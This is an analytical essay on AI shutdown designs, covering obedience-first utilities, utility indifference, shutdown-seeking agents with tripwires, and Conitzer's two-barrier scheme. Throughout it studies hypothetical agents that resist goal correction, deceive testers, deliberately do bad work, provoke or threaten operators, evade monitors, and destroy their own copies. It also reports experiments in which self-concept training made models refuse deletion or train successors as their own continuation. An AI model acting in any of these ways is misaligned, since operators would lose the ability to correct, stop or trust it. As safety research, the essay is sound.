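Ordinary numbers are Archimedean, meaning that enough small amounts add up to more than any large one. In a non-Archimedean utility, the third term in the title, some values outweigh any quantity of others. Benavoli and colleagues score each outcome with a pair of numbers, the first for obedience and the second for the task, and compare the second numbers only when the first are equal, as a dictionary orders words. Obeying and earning nothing, (1, 0), beats disobeying and earning a thousand, (0, 1000). Between two obedient plans, the robot picks the one with the higher task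 score.

The pair of scores meets all the conditions, but the conditions don't cover what the robot does to influence which order it receives. Obeying "stay on" and obeying "shut down" both score 1 for obedience, so only the task score separates them, and it is higher for "stay on" if the robot gets more done while running. Carey's faulty agent could still take its detour, because when it sets off, nobody has ordered it to stop yet.

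Benavoli and colleagues also expect trouble if the robot learns the scores from examples of human preferences. If the examples leave out what the person had ordered, the robot learns to prefer whichever state people chose more often, and it will block or cause shutdown accordingly. They recommend building in the obedience score and letting the robot learn only the value of tasks, but how to implement this remains open.

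### What each payment rule has to get right

A fixed payment must exceed V after an order to stop, or the agent ignores the order. It must also be lower than V when the person approves, or the agent would rather be stopped. For the confident Rob with 2% misleading answers, those values are about 2.8 and 44.9. A payment of either 3 or 40 would make Rob ask and obey, so the designers would need only a rough idea of Rob's beliefs. The range is wide because Rob's V falls sharply when Alice refuses. The V of Carey's faulty agent is 28 with or without the order, so no fixed payment can meet both conditions.

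Utility indifference doesn't require a correct reward function, because it compensates the agent for shutdown according to the agent's own estimates, even if those estimates have the wrong sign. But the compensation must offset what the agent would gain from every way of avoiding the button, including the smallest gain it would act on.

To set a finite bonus for obedience, a designer needs only an upper limit on what the agent believes its tasks are worth. In Carey's example that is 54, but a designer who trusted the intended formula would have guessed 2. Ranking obedience first removes the need for this estimate. Under all of these rules, an agent would still fail if it didn't recognise an order to stop or didn't know which of its actions carries it out.

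## Agents whose only final goal is to be shut down

Utility indifference requires designers to match an agent's shutdown reward exactly to what it would gain by continuing. Goldstein and Robinson avoid that calculation in *Shutdown seeking AI*. Their agent's only final goal is to be shut down, so it always prefers stopping to continuing. It does useful work only because people keep the off switch out of its reach and offer it shutdown in return.

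Zhang (2023) independently proposed almost the same design in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*. The title refers to a cartoon creature that appears in order to do one task, finds existence painful and vanishes once the task is finished.

### Work in exchange for shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson call their approach "beneficial goal misalignment". Most designers try to give an AI goals that match people's own, which are hard to state and hard to achieve. A shutdown goal is easy to state and easy to achieve, but useless to people. Designers therefore put the agent in an "unfriendly environment", which stops it from shutting down until it develops a capability they consider dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson give four examples:

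- The off button is in a safe, and the agent can open the safe only by cracking cryptographic codes. People offer it access in exchange for completed tasks.
- The instructions for shutting down are on a website, and the agent has no internet access.
- A robot is in a locked room, with a clearly marked button in the room next door.
- People order the agent not to shut down, so it can stop only by learning to disobey.

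The agent takes whichever route leads to shutdown most quickly and reliably. Suppose shutdown is worth 100, everything else is worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Reaching shutdown by doing the task takes 10 steps, so that route is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9. Cracking the safe takes 30 steps and is worth 4.2, so the agent does the task. If it later learns to crack the safe in 5 steps, that route is worth 59, and the agent shuts itself down instead of doing the task.

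The agent also has to believe that people will keep their promise. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that they will, the task is worth only 3.5 and the agent starts on the safe. Operators have a reason to break the promise, because they would like to keep an agent that has just done good work.

A reader of Zhang's post argued that a clever AI would refuse to work in exchange for being shut down. People build such an AI because they expect it to accept this bargain. If it were the kind of AI that refuses, nobody would have built it, and it would have preferred never to exist. Zhang replied that an AI capable of this reasoning ought to be shutting itself down anyway. The argument also depends on an unusual theory of choice. An agent that simply maximises its expected reward gains nothing by refusing, because it already exists.

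Another reader objected that creating a mind that wishes not to exist could be as bad as creating one in constant suffering. Zhang added the objection to the post's list of problems, but suspected that the comparison came from thinking about suicidal people and that an unmet wish for shutdown might be no worse than any other unmet goal.

### Specifying and rewarding shutdown

The first benefit Goldstein and Robinson claim is that shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing. Designers could define it as the agent's computing use falling below a threshold. To train the agent to pursue this goal, they could put a shutdown button in the training environment and give the agent a large reward whenever it presses the button. The same goal would work for any job, since only the task that earns shutdown would change.

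Goldstein and Robinson also think this would be considerably easier than training the exact balance that utility indifference needs. The running example supports them, because the agent ranks its routes in the same order whether shutdown is worth 90 or 110.

But designers still have to specify the task the agent must do to be shut down, and one reader of the draft pointed out that this task raises most of the usual alignment problems. If people promise to shut the agent down in return for 1,000 paperclips and count them with a camera, the agent can get itself shut down by fooling the camera.

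The agent may also learn to value pressing the shutdown button instead of shutting down. The two always happen together in training, so the reward reinforces an interest in either one. An agent that values the press would disable the button so that it could keep pressing it without shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal deeper into the learning process, for example with the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied. That removes the button from the reward function, but a trained agent may still not pursue its reward. Designers could also disconnect the button in some training episodes and reward only real shutdowns. Conitzer suggests giving the agent the single goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down.

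Another possible mistake is to create an agent that tries to maximise the number of times it shuts down. In the example, one shutdown now is worth 100. Shutting down now, then restarting and shutting down again every 5 steps, is worth 100 × (1 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰ + …) = 244, so the agent would want control of the on switch too. Goldstein and Robinson accept that such an agent would be particularly likely to take extreme actions, and don't offer a specific remedy.

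The pseudonymous writer Gwern doubted that the training would generalise at all. In the online discussion of the 2023 draft of *Shutdown seeking AI*, Gwern gave the example of Gato, a single DeepMind network that plays games, holds conversations and controls robots. Gwern argued that such a model would learn to use the button only in the training world that rewards doing so, and would detect almost at once when it was somewhere else. Ordering an AI both to want shutdown and not to shut down would not help either, because the model would learn the contradiction as one more special case.

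Goldstein answered that designers could write the goal in English. A language agent stores its goals and memories as text and uses a language model to act on them, and "your goal is to be shut down" is fairly well defined. Gwern replied that the language model is the same kind of network as Gato and learns in the same way, so the agent built around it is no safer. Another participant thought the structure around the model was what mattered. A written goal avoids the button-pressing lessons, but it competes with everything else the model has learned, including the habit of finishing what users ask for.

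Thorstad is more optimistic about generalisation. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will also refuse to steal an albino snake, because it has learned what theft is. Thorstad expects models to generalise a willingness to honour shutdown requests in the same way, especially urgent and well-justified ones. This weakens Gwern's claim that the lesson would stay in one environment. But Thorstad's agent only has to comply when asked, whereas a shutdown-seeking agent has to rank shutdown above all its other aims, even when nobody has mentioned it. A model that generalises well might still learn from its training that pressing the button wins one particular game.

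### An agent that cannot go on securing its success

An agent with a modest goal may pursue it without limit, which Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. They describe an agent that maximises expected utility, never treats any outcome as impossible, and cares only about having made at least 1,000 paperclips. After making a million, it might be only 99.999% sure it has succeeded. More paperclips would make it slightly surer, so it keeps going until it competes with people for resources. If designers ask for exactly 1,000, it may count them over and over.

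A shutdown-seeking agent can't act after it succeeds, because it is off. It also can't wrongly believe it has succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson borrow Descartes' argument that anything that thinks can be certain it exists. By that argument, an agent that is still thinking knows it has not shut down.

These arguments don't cover what the agent does before it presses the button. Suppose it gets 100 if it stays off for good and 0 if someone revives it. It puts the chance of revival at 1%, and could cut that to 0.1% by preparing for 10 steps:

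| Discount factor | Press now | Prepare, then press |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99 | 34.8 |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 99.8 |

A patient agent prepares before it presses the shutdown button, but designers can't solve this just by making the agent impatient enough to press at once. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a shutdown 100 steps away is worth only 0.003% as much as an immediate one, so an agent with a long project to finish before shutdown would abandon it for almost any quicker way to be shut down.

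An agent's preparations depend on whether it wants temporary or permanent shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson expect an agent that wants temporary shutdown to set up cyber defences first, so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. This is more likely if it also has a second goal to return to, such as making paperclips. They think an agent that wants permanent shutdown has less reason to entrench itself. Slime Mold Time Mold agrees in *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), and imagines an AI that wants to sleep killing everyone who might wake it, while an AI that wants to die has no need to.

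Several forum readers thought the opposite. They argued that people could restore the AI from a backup, so it might destroy humanity before shutting down, or leave another AI behind to do so. Their argument is stronger if the agent regards the restored copy as itself, because deleting the running program then wouldn't achieve its goal while a backup exists.

Goldstein and Robinson answer that an agent that tries to disempower people before shutting down risks being stopped, so simply trying to shut down is more reliable. They add that people who notice a takeover attempt could let the agent shut down immediately. The second point undermines the first. Suppose the agent values a shutdown that is certain to last at 100 and pressing the button now at 99, and a takeover attempt has probability q of securing the lasting shutdown. If people keep the agent running after a failed attempt, trying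 is worth 100q, which exceeds 99 only when q is above 99%. If they let it shut down, failure is still worth 99 and trying is worth 99 + q, so, ignoring delay, the agent loses nothing by trying.

The motive to prevent revival also conflicts with Goldstein and Robinson's plan. When an agent shuts down too early, they want its developers to improve the environment and try again with a new version, which the agent might count as itself.

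### A dangerous capability spent on stopping

Goldstein and Robinson think the biggest benefit of such an agent may be that it acts as a tripwire. Operators would normally have to keep checking a released AI for new capabilities. If this agent learns to hack, it uses that ability to shut itself down, which alerts the operators to the new capability.

Zhang suggests giving the agent several tripwire problems. A hard general problem would limit how capable the agent could become. An easy problem just outside its assigned field would detect whether it was thinking about other subjects. A third could be hidden so that only an agent that understood its own situation would notice it.

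Zhang admits that there may be no problem of the right difficulty, because one hard enough to keep a useful AI working might be solvable only by an AI that is already out of control. Goldstein and Robinson are not very worried about obstacles that are too easy, because if the agent shuts down immediately, its makers lose some work but learn something about designing environments. If the obstacle is too hard or tests the wrong skill, they get no such warning. An agent that must open a cryptographic safe to shut down could become very good at deceiving people without getting any better at cracking codes, and it would have a reason to deceive people into shutting it down.

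The arrangement also gives the agent a reason to learn to hack, which is the capability its makers fear. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent would use it only to shut down, and that other AIs would want it too because hacking is useful for most goals. This is reassuring only if the agent goes straight from learning to hack to opening the safe, since it could do damage if it has to practise on real systems first.

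The draft of *Shutdown seeking AI* includes another answer that the published paper leaves out. Designers could give the agent the conditional goal of shutting down if it can. Goldstein and Robinson interpreted this as "either don't develop the dangerous capability, or shut down". An agent that never learns to hack meets this goal automatically, so it has no reason to learn how. But because its goal is already met, people can't get it to work by offering to shut it down. Designers would have to give it a second goal to make it useful.

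Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development. Engineers could test their methods on these AIs, then build AIs with other goals for release. The released AIs would not become less useful by finding ways to stop early, but they would have no tripwire and would have the usual reasons to avoid shutdown.

### What counts as the agent itself

Gwern's main objection was that "shut yourself down" has no clear meaning for modern AI. For AutoGPT, a hobbyist program from 2023 that ran a language model repeatedly to work through a task, it could mean ending one calculation, which ends anyway after producing a token. It could also mean stopping every running copy, or erasing the model's weights from every computer, including the hosting company's. Engineers also compress models, average them together and retrain them. By a strict mathematical standard, each result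 is a different model, so an AI that wanted to end itself would have no reason to care if the others ran forever.

Designers could instead tell the agent that "itself" includes anything that would be dangerous if left running. Gwern objected that to apply this rule, an AI would already have to recognise what is harmful, which is a much harder problem than shutdown.

Goldstein replied that a language agent could count as off once it stopped adding to its stored memories. Gwern answered that the agent could still act on old memories, for example by writing a program that copied it onto other machines, or could store new memories elsewhere. Goldstein's other reply was that an agent with human-level intelligence would have its own idea of what counts as "yourself", and designers could use that idea to define shutdown.

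That leaves open which idea the agent would have. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how much the choice matters. They trained five open-weight models on short dialogues that defined "I" as the model's weights, its running process, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues described what the model was and when it would end, but gave it no wishes about either. Hao and Ho then asked about an identical deployment (another running system with the same weights, context, goal and preferences) and about replacing the model, which meant ending its process and deleting its weights:

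| "I" means | Calls an identical deployment itself | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Process | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |

A model trained to identify with its weights usually accepted replacement if the same weights would keep running elsewhere. A model trained to identify with its process almost always refused, because its process would end either way. In a separate test, the model trained to identify with its weights refused to let people delete every copy of them 45 percentage points more often than the original model did. The models were choosing between options in imagined situations and had no means of carrying out their choices.

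Hao and Ho didn't train any model to want shutdown, but their results suggest a dilemma for designers who do. An agent that identifies with its process is satisfied when that process ends and has no reason to stop other copies, so the tripwire would halt only one copy. An agent that identifies with its weights wants every copy gone, including backups and copies on other people's computers, and might do a lot of damage to get rid of them. In a footnote, Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge an extreme version, in which an AI that identifies with all similar AIs tries to destroy the world to make sure all of itself is off. They also mention an AI that believes it dies whenever it changes or splits in two, which could achieve its goal while still running.

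Goldstein's later work treats AI identity as a serious practical problem. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself and works with models from other companies. When the group breaks the law, nobody can say how many AIs were involved. They propose that AIs run registered companies that own money and computing power. The AIs in charge would then have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals.

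### Whether successors would share the goal

A shutdown-seeking agent may build other AIs to help with its task. For example, if people promise to shut it down once it has made enough paperclips, it might create specialist AIs to run the factory. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to account for the risk, as human designers do, that its creations might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one dangerously. They think the agent would probably give its helpers a shutdown goal too, since this is a general way to make an AI safe.

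Gwern replied that the agent's goal concerns only itself, so it has no reason to care what a helper wants if the helper isn't part of "itself". Helpers that want to keep running might also do the task better. Selection would add to the problem by favoring AIs that don't shut themselves down, since those that do leave the population, even before users start removing an inconvenient safety feature.

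Another commenter described how this could go wrong. An agent builds a research assistant that wants to escape, and contains it just long enough for people to approve the work. After people keep their promise and shut the agent down, the assistant starts trying to get out.

The comparison with human designers fails in this example because people have to live with the AIs they build, while the agent needs its helpers to behave only until it is off. Arbel and colleagues' argument about companies doesn't apply either. Their AI managers choose partners carefully because a bad choice could lose them resources they need later, but an agent about to shut down permanently won't need any.

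Goldstein's prediction is more plausible if the agent counts its successors as itself, since its own shutdown would then be incomplete until they stopped too. There is some evidence that this kind of identification affects how models build successors. In Hao and Ho's experiment, an operator told models to configure a more capable successor. The original models made it follow the operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences instead trained it as their own continuation in 43% to 48% of cases. But an agent that extends its shutdown goal to its successors would probably also extend it to its other copies, which would give it a motive to destroy them.

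### Removing or losing the shutdown goal

A shutdown-seeking agent may be hard to correct, even if it is easy to stop. Replacing its goal would make it less likely to shut down, so it has a reason to resist the change. Goldstein and Robinson accept this but argue that an AI can be safe without letting people change its goal, provided that it lets them shut it down. Engineers could switch it off and then retrain it, as long as the agent doesn't count retraining as revival.

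Deception during testing is one of two failures that Goldstein and Robinson say their design doesn't really help with. An AI with a dangerous goal could realise that people are testing it and imitate a safe AI until they release it. Slime Mold Time Mold suggests checking an AI's goal by giving it the chance to shut itself down. But an AI with a different goal might take that chance if it expected people to restart it and trust it. Even if the shutdown were permanent, an AI that cared about its goal more than its own survival might shut itself down so that people would release its copies.

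The other failure is that the AI might lose its shutdown goal. People's desires change on a whim, and sometimes deliberately, as when someone fights an addiction, and an AI's might too. Its reason to protect the goal would discourage it from changing the goal on purpose, but further training could still change it by accident. Operators might not notice, because the AI could keep doing its tasks. They might find out only when it learned to open the safe but didn't press the button.

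## Shutdown as the first goal and useful work as the second

An agent that wants only to shut down does useful work because people promise to switch it off afterwards. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer considers giving the agent a second goal of being helpful, which it pursues if it fails to shut down quickly and gracefully. A weak agent then does useful work because it can't shut itself down, while an agent strong enough to be dangerous shuts itself down.

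With useful work as its second goal, the agent values the work itself, so it doesn't have to trust people to keep a promise. Zhang's agent in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* also wants to do its task but wants to shut down more. Both designs deliberately break Thornley's rule that an agent shouldn't try to cause its own shutdown.

### A weak barrier inside a strong one

Conitzer puts the agent behind two barriers, with a simple and reliable shutdown button between them. The outer barrier is as strong as engineers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any ability that would worry the developers can get through it and reach the button.

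The agent works for people through a restricted channel, such as text messages. This limits how strong the outer barrier can be, because a persuasive agent could talk someone into letting it out. Getting past the inner barrier must therefore take less social skill than manipulating people does. Conitzer doubts that developers can safely avoid the problem by reading the agent's work only after it has shut down, since the agent might write something that tricks them into restarting it outside the barriers.

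Most off-switch proposals rely on people to recognise when an agent has become dangerous and switch it off, even though they lose its benefits. Conitzer's agent, like the one in *Shutdown seeking AI*, aims to set off its own tripwire, so nobody has to notice that it has become dangerous. But developers must still work out in advance which abilities are dangerous and build a tripwire for each.

The word "gracefully" in the first goal also has to rule out many kinds of harmful behavior. Without it, the agent might do enormous damage to stop, or first build other AIs to make sure it stays off. Conitzer would tell the agent that the button is the preferred way to shut down and that breaking through the outer barrier is not. Research on limiting an AI's side effects could help designers state this requirement more precisely.

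### What a strict order does that a large reward does not

Designers could instead add a large shutdown reward to the value of the agent's work, but the reward would have to exceed the value the agent expects from continuing to work. The safeguard is meant for agents that turn out stronger than anyone expected, and such an agent may also expect to get far more work done, so the reward may be too small.

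Under a strict order, the agent first compares plans by their chance of shutdown and considers useful work only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues' pair of scores works the same way, with obedience in place of shutdown.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the difference to an assumption called continuity. It requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is shutdown, B is a good day's work and C is a slightly worse day's work. If shutdown takes strict priority over work, a gamble with any chance of A is better than B, and a gamble with no chance of A is C, which is worse than B. No gamble is exactly as good as B, so no single scale of value can represent these preferences.

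In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a matching result for reinforcement learning. No single reward function ranks every possible way of behaving the same way a strict order of goals does, except in trivial cases, such as when the two goals always agree.

A finite reward can still come close to putting shutdown strictly first. If work is worth at most 10, a shutdown reward of 1,000 makes a one-percentage-point difference in the chance of shutdown worth as much as all the work. For a difference of one in a million, the reward has to be 10 million. No finite reward is always large enough, because the difference can be arbitrarily small. Nayebi can use finite weights to put deference first because the task score has an upper limit and the deference score changes by a fixed amount, from −1 to 1, when the agent defers.

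### The effort an agent may waste on getting out

The strict order also makes the agent a poor worker. Suppose an hour spent looking for a way to get shut down has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and an hour of work is worth 1. With a shutdown reward of 100, the hour of searching is worth at most 0.0001, so the agent works. Under a strict order, it keeps searching and never works.

Even when the second goal does work, it only settles exact ties, which are rare in a complicated world. If two answers to a user's question are equally likely to lead to shutdown, the agent gives the more helpful one. If one is even slightly more likely to lead to shutdown, the agent gives that one, however bad it is.

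Conitzer accepts that a straightforward version built on one of today's language models might waste its time like this, but expects designers to be able to avoid it. They could ensure that, after briefly trying to get shut down, the agent does best to give up and work on the task, at least for a good while. Companies would also have a commercial reason to build AIs that make this decision well.

For a strictly ordered agent, this works only if further searching has no chance of success. In Conitzer's wording, the second goal applies if the agent fails at the first, which suggests that designers could instead define failure, for example as an hour of unsuccessful attempts. The commercial incentive is less reassuring, because it rewards companies for making the agent work, which they could also do by weakening its wish to shut down.

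Engineers who train strictly ordered agents already relax the order slightly. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that treat two actions as tied if their values for the first goal differ by less than a small tolerance. If shutdown is worth 100 and the tolerance is 0.01, the one-in-a-million search ties with working, so the agent works. If the agent gains an ability that gives it a 50% chance of getting out, the difference is about 50, and it tries to reach the shutdown button.

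The tolerance can also make an agent put off shutting down. Suppose the agent can already reach the button, but could work for one more step first:

| Discount factor | Value lost by waiting one step | Counts as a tie? | Most the agent may lose in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | no | 1 |
| 0.99999 | 0.001 | yes | 1,000 |

The last column uses Skalse and colleagues' proof that the total loss on the first goal is at most the tolerance divided by one minus the discount factor. For the patient agent, that limit is more than shutdown is worth, so the agent could stay within it and never shut down. At each step, it could decide that one more step of work makes no difference. A smaller tolerance would prevent this but bring back some of the wasted searching, and designers usually can't calculate the right value in advance.

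Conitzer worries that a company might leave out the shutdown goal to avoid wasting even a little time. Thorstad uses the term "safety tax" for the usefulness lost to a safety measure, and argues that whether such a tax is worth accepting depends on how much agents really resist shutdown. Companies do sometimes accept one. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new monitoring of its models requires about 20% extra computing.

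### A theorem with four assumptions

Conitzer also sketches a proof that the design would keep people safe. It describes each AI by a capabilities vector, which is a list of scores for its different abilities. One vector is lower than another if every score in it is lower. For every dangerous vector **c**, the proof assumes that there is a lower vector **a** such that:

1. Any AI with capabilities **a** or above can get through the inner barrier.
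2. Developers will at some point try out an AI with capabilities **b**, between **a** and **c**, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI will immediately get through the inner barrier and press the button.
4. Developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

The informal theorem is that developers will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. Suppose that a single ability becomes dangerous at level 8, that an AI can get through an inner barrier at level 5, and that developers create an AI at level 8. They must already have tested a weaker one, say at level 6. That AI could get through the barrier, so it did, and it pressed the button. The developers then stopped building stronger AIs, so the one at level 8 can't exist.

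Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and uses the proof to show how much has to go right.

Suppose the developers let an AI reach its shutdown button by hacking but not by persuasion, because nobody foresaw that it could become dangerously persuasive. An AI with a hacking score of 2 and a persuasion score of 9 can manipulate people but can't reach the button, so it stays on and pursues its second goal. With luck, a model's hacking will improve before its persuasion does. It would then shut itself down, giving the developers a chance to reconsider.

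If the developers jump straight from level 4 to level 9, they will have created a dangerous AI before any AI shuts down. The design might still work, since an AI at level 9 can easily reach the button. But it may also be able to get through the outer barrier, so safety then depends on the AI preferring the button.

Conitzer gives the example of a model that has previously been trained, or instructed at a higher level, to complete every objective it receives. If told to shut down first and help second, it might postpone shutdown until it has helped as much as possible, perhaps making major changes to the world on the way. An AI might also come to value its own survival, or its training might have produced a goal that looks right only during evaluation. In all these cases, developers who see that the model at level 6 hasn't shut down could easily conclude that it is too weak to do so and move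 on to level 7.

After a shutdown at level 6, developers might raise the inner barrier to 7 and try again. If they keep doing this, the barrier eventually passes level 8, and a dangerous AI can no longer reach the button. Conitzer thinks restarting might make sense if developers first study what happened and learn something that makes them comfortable continuing. But even if they address each ability as it appears, a dangerous one they didn't anticipate will probably emerge eventually. Competition also pushes developers to continue, since any that stop fall behind others willing to take more risk.

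Events at OpenAI in 2026 give some evidence about what developers do after a warning, although they didn't involve a shutdown goal. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Separately, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had confirmed that rating (InfoQ, *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026) by the time it released Astra in early September, about a month after pausing it (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026). It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for a successor, on 17 November.

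So a leading developer did stop when it saw a dangerous ability, and it strengthened its safeguards before continuing. But the theorem assumes that developers stop building stronger AIs altogether. It also covers only the abilities an AI has when developers create it. If a deployed agent gains new tools or learns from a published discovery, it can become dangerous without anyone creating a new model.

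### Pressing the button and being off

Designers also have to decide exactly what the first goal is. An agent that values pressing the shutdown button may find a way to press it and stay on, while one that values being off may find a more destructive way to shut down than pressing the button. Conitzer's combined goal, pressing the button and thereby shutting down, is meant to avoid both problems.

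This goal gives the agent a reason to keep its button working, a reason that an agent under utility indifference lacks. If the button's cable frayed, the agent would want to repair it. If the first goal strictly outranks the second, though, the agent would put the repair ahead of all its work, and might guard the button against the people who maintain it.

### Agents that help each other shut down

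An agent with a shutdown goal is unlikely to be the only one, and it might decide to help the others shut down. Whether it does depends on its decision theory, which is its rule for evaluating choices. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its actions cause. Helping another AI shut down doesn't cause its own shutdown, so it would have no reason to help. Under evidential decision theory, the agent also considers what its actions are evidence of. If similar AIs tend to make similar choices, its choice to help is some evidence that others will help it. Under functional decision theory, it would reach a similar conclusion by considering what would happen if every agent that reasons the same way made the same choice.

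Ranking shutdown strictly first strengthens this motive, because the agent would act on even very weak evidence that helping makes its own shutdown more likely. Conitzer worries that a capable agent might go out into the world to help other AIs just before it shuts down. An evidential agent that is already about to press its shutdown button would probably gain nothing from this, since it can be sure of its own shutdown. A functional agent might still help, because it would want agents in its position to help. Conitzer suggests changing the goal to shutting down without help from other AIs, which might be enough to prevent this.

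### Depending on a system that may stop

The barriers might also hold for years. People could come to rely on a very capable AI, perhaps for their survival, before it finds a way to shut itself down. If it has a 0.1% chance of finding one each day, it has about a two in three chance of finding one within three years.

People could fall back on an earlier, less capable model. But if the AI learned how to get out from a widely publicised discovery, the earlier model and every other copy that people depend on might be able to use that discovery too.

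Conitzer therefore prefers exits that an AI gets through either on the first try or never. They would also reduce wasted effort, since an agent that failed would have no reason to keep trying. Such exits suit a model whose abilities stay fixed after testing. But if a deployed agent becomes more capable over time, an exit it can't try again won't stop it when it becomes dangerous.

### Whether adding the shutdown goal can do harm

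Developers could do everything possible to make the second goal safe, then put the shutdown goal above it in case they fail. Conitzer asks whether one could prove that this never makes people less safe and sometimes makes them safer, though it wastes some computing. Such a proof wouldn't require developers to foresee every danger, but it would have to assume that people want any AI with worrying abilities to stop, because an AI that the safeguard shuts down might have turned out to be wonderful.

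Even with that assumption, the claim doesn't hold for every safeguard. Nayebi's agent gets a deference score of 1 for waiting for a person's decision and −1 for shutting itself down. Developers have to choose between the two safeguards, because an agent that ranks shutdown above deference stops deferring as soon as it can reach the button, and one that ranks deference first never presses the button while it can wait for instructions.

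The shutdown goal could also weaken monitoring. An AI's attempt to get past a barrier is normally a strong sign that something has gone wrong. If every agent is supposed to try to get past the inner barrier, monitors have to work out which attempts are harmless.

The shutdown goal also gives safe agents a new motive to get out. Suppose that out of 1,000 AIs, 5 are dangerous, and the goal stops 4 of them. The other 995 would have done their work without trying to get out, but now they all want to. If 1 in 200 of them causes equally serious damage in the attempt, the goal causes about 5 disasters while preventing 4. An agent that can't get past the inner barrier might also try to frighten or provoke people into switching it off.

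## Manipulation and threats by agents that want to be shut down

An agent that wants to shut down but can't reach its own shutdown button has to get someone else to press it. People install the button to stop an agent that behaves badly, so an agent that wants it pressed has a reason to behave badly. Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents for this reason.

Under utility indifference, an agent whose compensating reward for shutdown is too large also wants its shutdown button pressed, but it values its ordinary work and will sacrifice only a limited amount of it to get that. An agent whose only goal is shutdown has no such limit, because it loses nothing by neglecting or ruining its task unless the task is the quickest way to get the button pressed.

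### Persuasion, bad work and threats

The mildest method is persuasion. The agent might point out a real fault in itself or invent one. It could also do its work badly on purpose, or misbehave until people give up on it. The most serious method is to threaten or cause harm so that people switch it off to protect themselves.

Persuasion and bad work mainly make the agent less useful, while threats make it dangerous. *Shutdown seeking AI* presents the objection as a possible dilemma in which the agent is either unsafe or not useful. Goldstein and Robinson add that skills other than social ones can also cause the problem. An agent that learns to hack might use that ability to annoy or frighten people into shutting it down, instead of opening the safe that holds the shutdown button.

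Their 2023 draft argued more confidently that successful manipulation would do people no significant harm, because its only result would be the agent's shutdown. That may be true of persuasion, but the argument leaves out whatever the agent does before people give in.

### When provoking people is quicker than working

Suppose every step of running costs an agent 1, being off costs nothing, and there is no discounting. People will switch the agent off when it finishes a task that takes 100 steps, so doing the task brings a return of −100. The agent could instead spend 5 steps provoking people, which makes them switch it off 90% of the time. If that fails, it still has the 100-step task to do. The expected return is

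−(5 + 0.1 × 100) = −15

so the agent provokes them. With these numbers, it would do the task only if the task took fewer than about 5.6 steps.

A reader of the 2023 draft made the same point without the arithmetic. The reader argued that provoking shutdown may not matter much on small, easy tasks, but that people want advanced AI for hard tasks, such as automating research, where it is far easier to fail badly enough that someone switches the system off.

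Slime Mold Time Mold says the design needs the task to be easier than self-shutdown, and self-shutdown to be easier than harming people. The idea is named "Meeseeks alignment" after a cartoon in which a character called Jerry gives creatures called Meeseeks a task that is too hard, and they decide that killing him would be easier. Lengthening a task can change this order even if nothing else changes, because provocation takes 5 steps regardless of the task's length.

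In the comments on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a reader asked whether the agent would bully its operators into shutting it down. One reply was that it could do so only if it understood its own situation, which the tripwires are partly meant to detect. A planned threat does require that understanding, but an agent can also learn to provoke people by trial and error. If a robot in training loses reward at every step, and operators stop it whenever it knocks things over, training will make it knock things over more often, even if it doesn't know what an operator is.

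### Making a provoked shutdown slow

Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that is supposed to make cute pictures of animals but makes disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. They suggest giving the next version a "slow shutdown" if it misbehaves. Operators would cut its computing power until it was almost off, leaving it too little to manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown. The agent might then judge that doing the task was a better way to get shut down.

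In the example, operators could stretch a provoked shutdown over 120 further steps. If each of those steps still costs 1, provoking people has an expected return of −(5 + 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 100) = −123, and the agent does the task. The result depends on the details:

| How people shut the agent down | Return from the task | Return from provoking |
|---|---|---|
| At once | −100 | −15 |
| Over 120 steps if it misbehaved | −100 | −123 |
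| The same, but each slow step costs only 0.1 | −100 | −25.8 |
| Over 120 steps every time | −220 | −135 |

The off switch's delay has to be more than about 94 steps, almost as long as the task. For a task that takes a month, the switch would have to take nearly a month. It would be slow when the agent was misbehaving, which is when people most need to shut it down quickly.

Cutting the agent's computing power immediately makes the wait less dangerous, although it doesn't stop anything the agent has already started. But the agent must still dislike the wait. If it dislikes running at a tenth of its normal power a tenth as much as running at full power, the delay has to be more than 944 steps. And if designers define shutdown as computing use below some threshold, the agent's use during the wait has to stay above that threshold, or the agent will already have what it wants.

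The last row of the table shows that operators can't use the slow switch in every case. They have to distinguish deliberate misbehaviour from accidental failure, but an agent that wants a fast shutdown will try to make its misbehaviour look like a fault.

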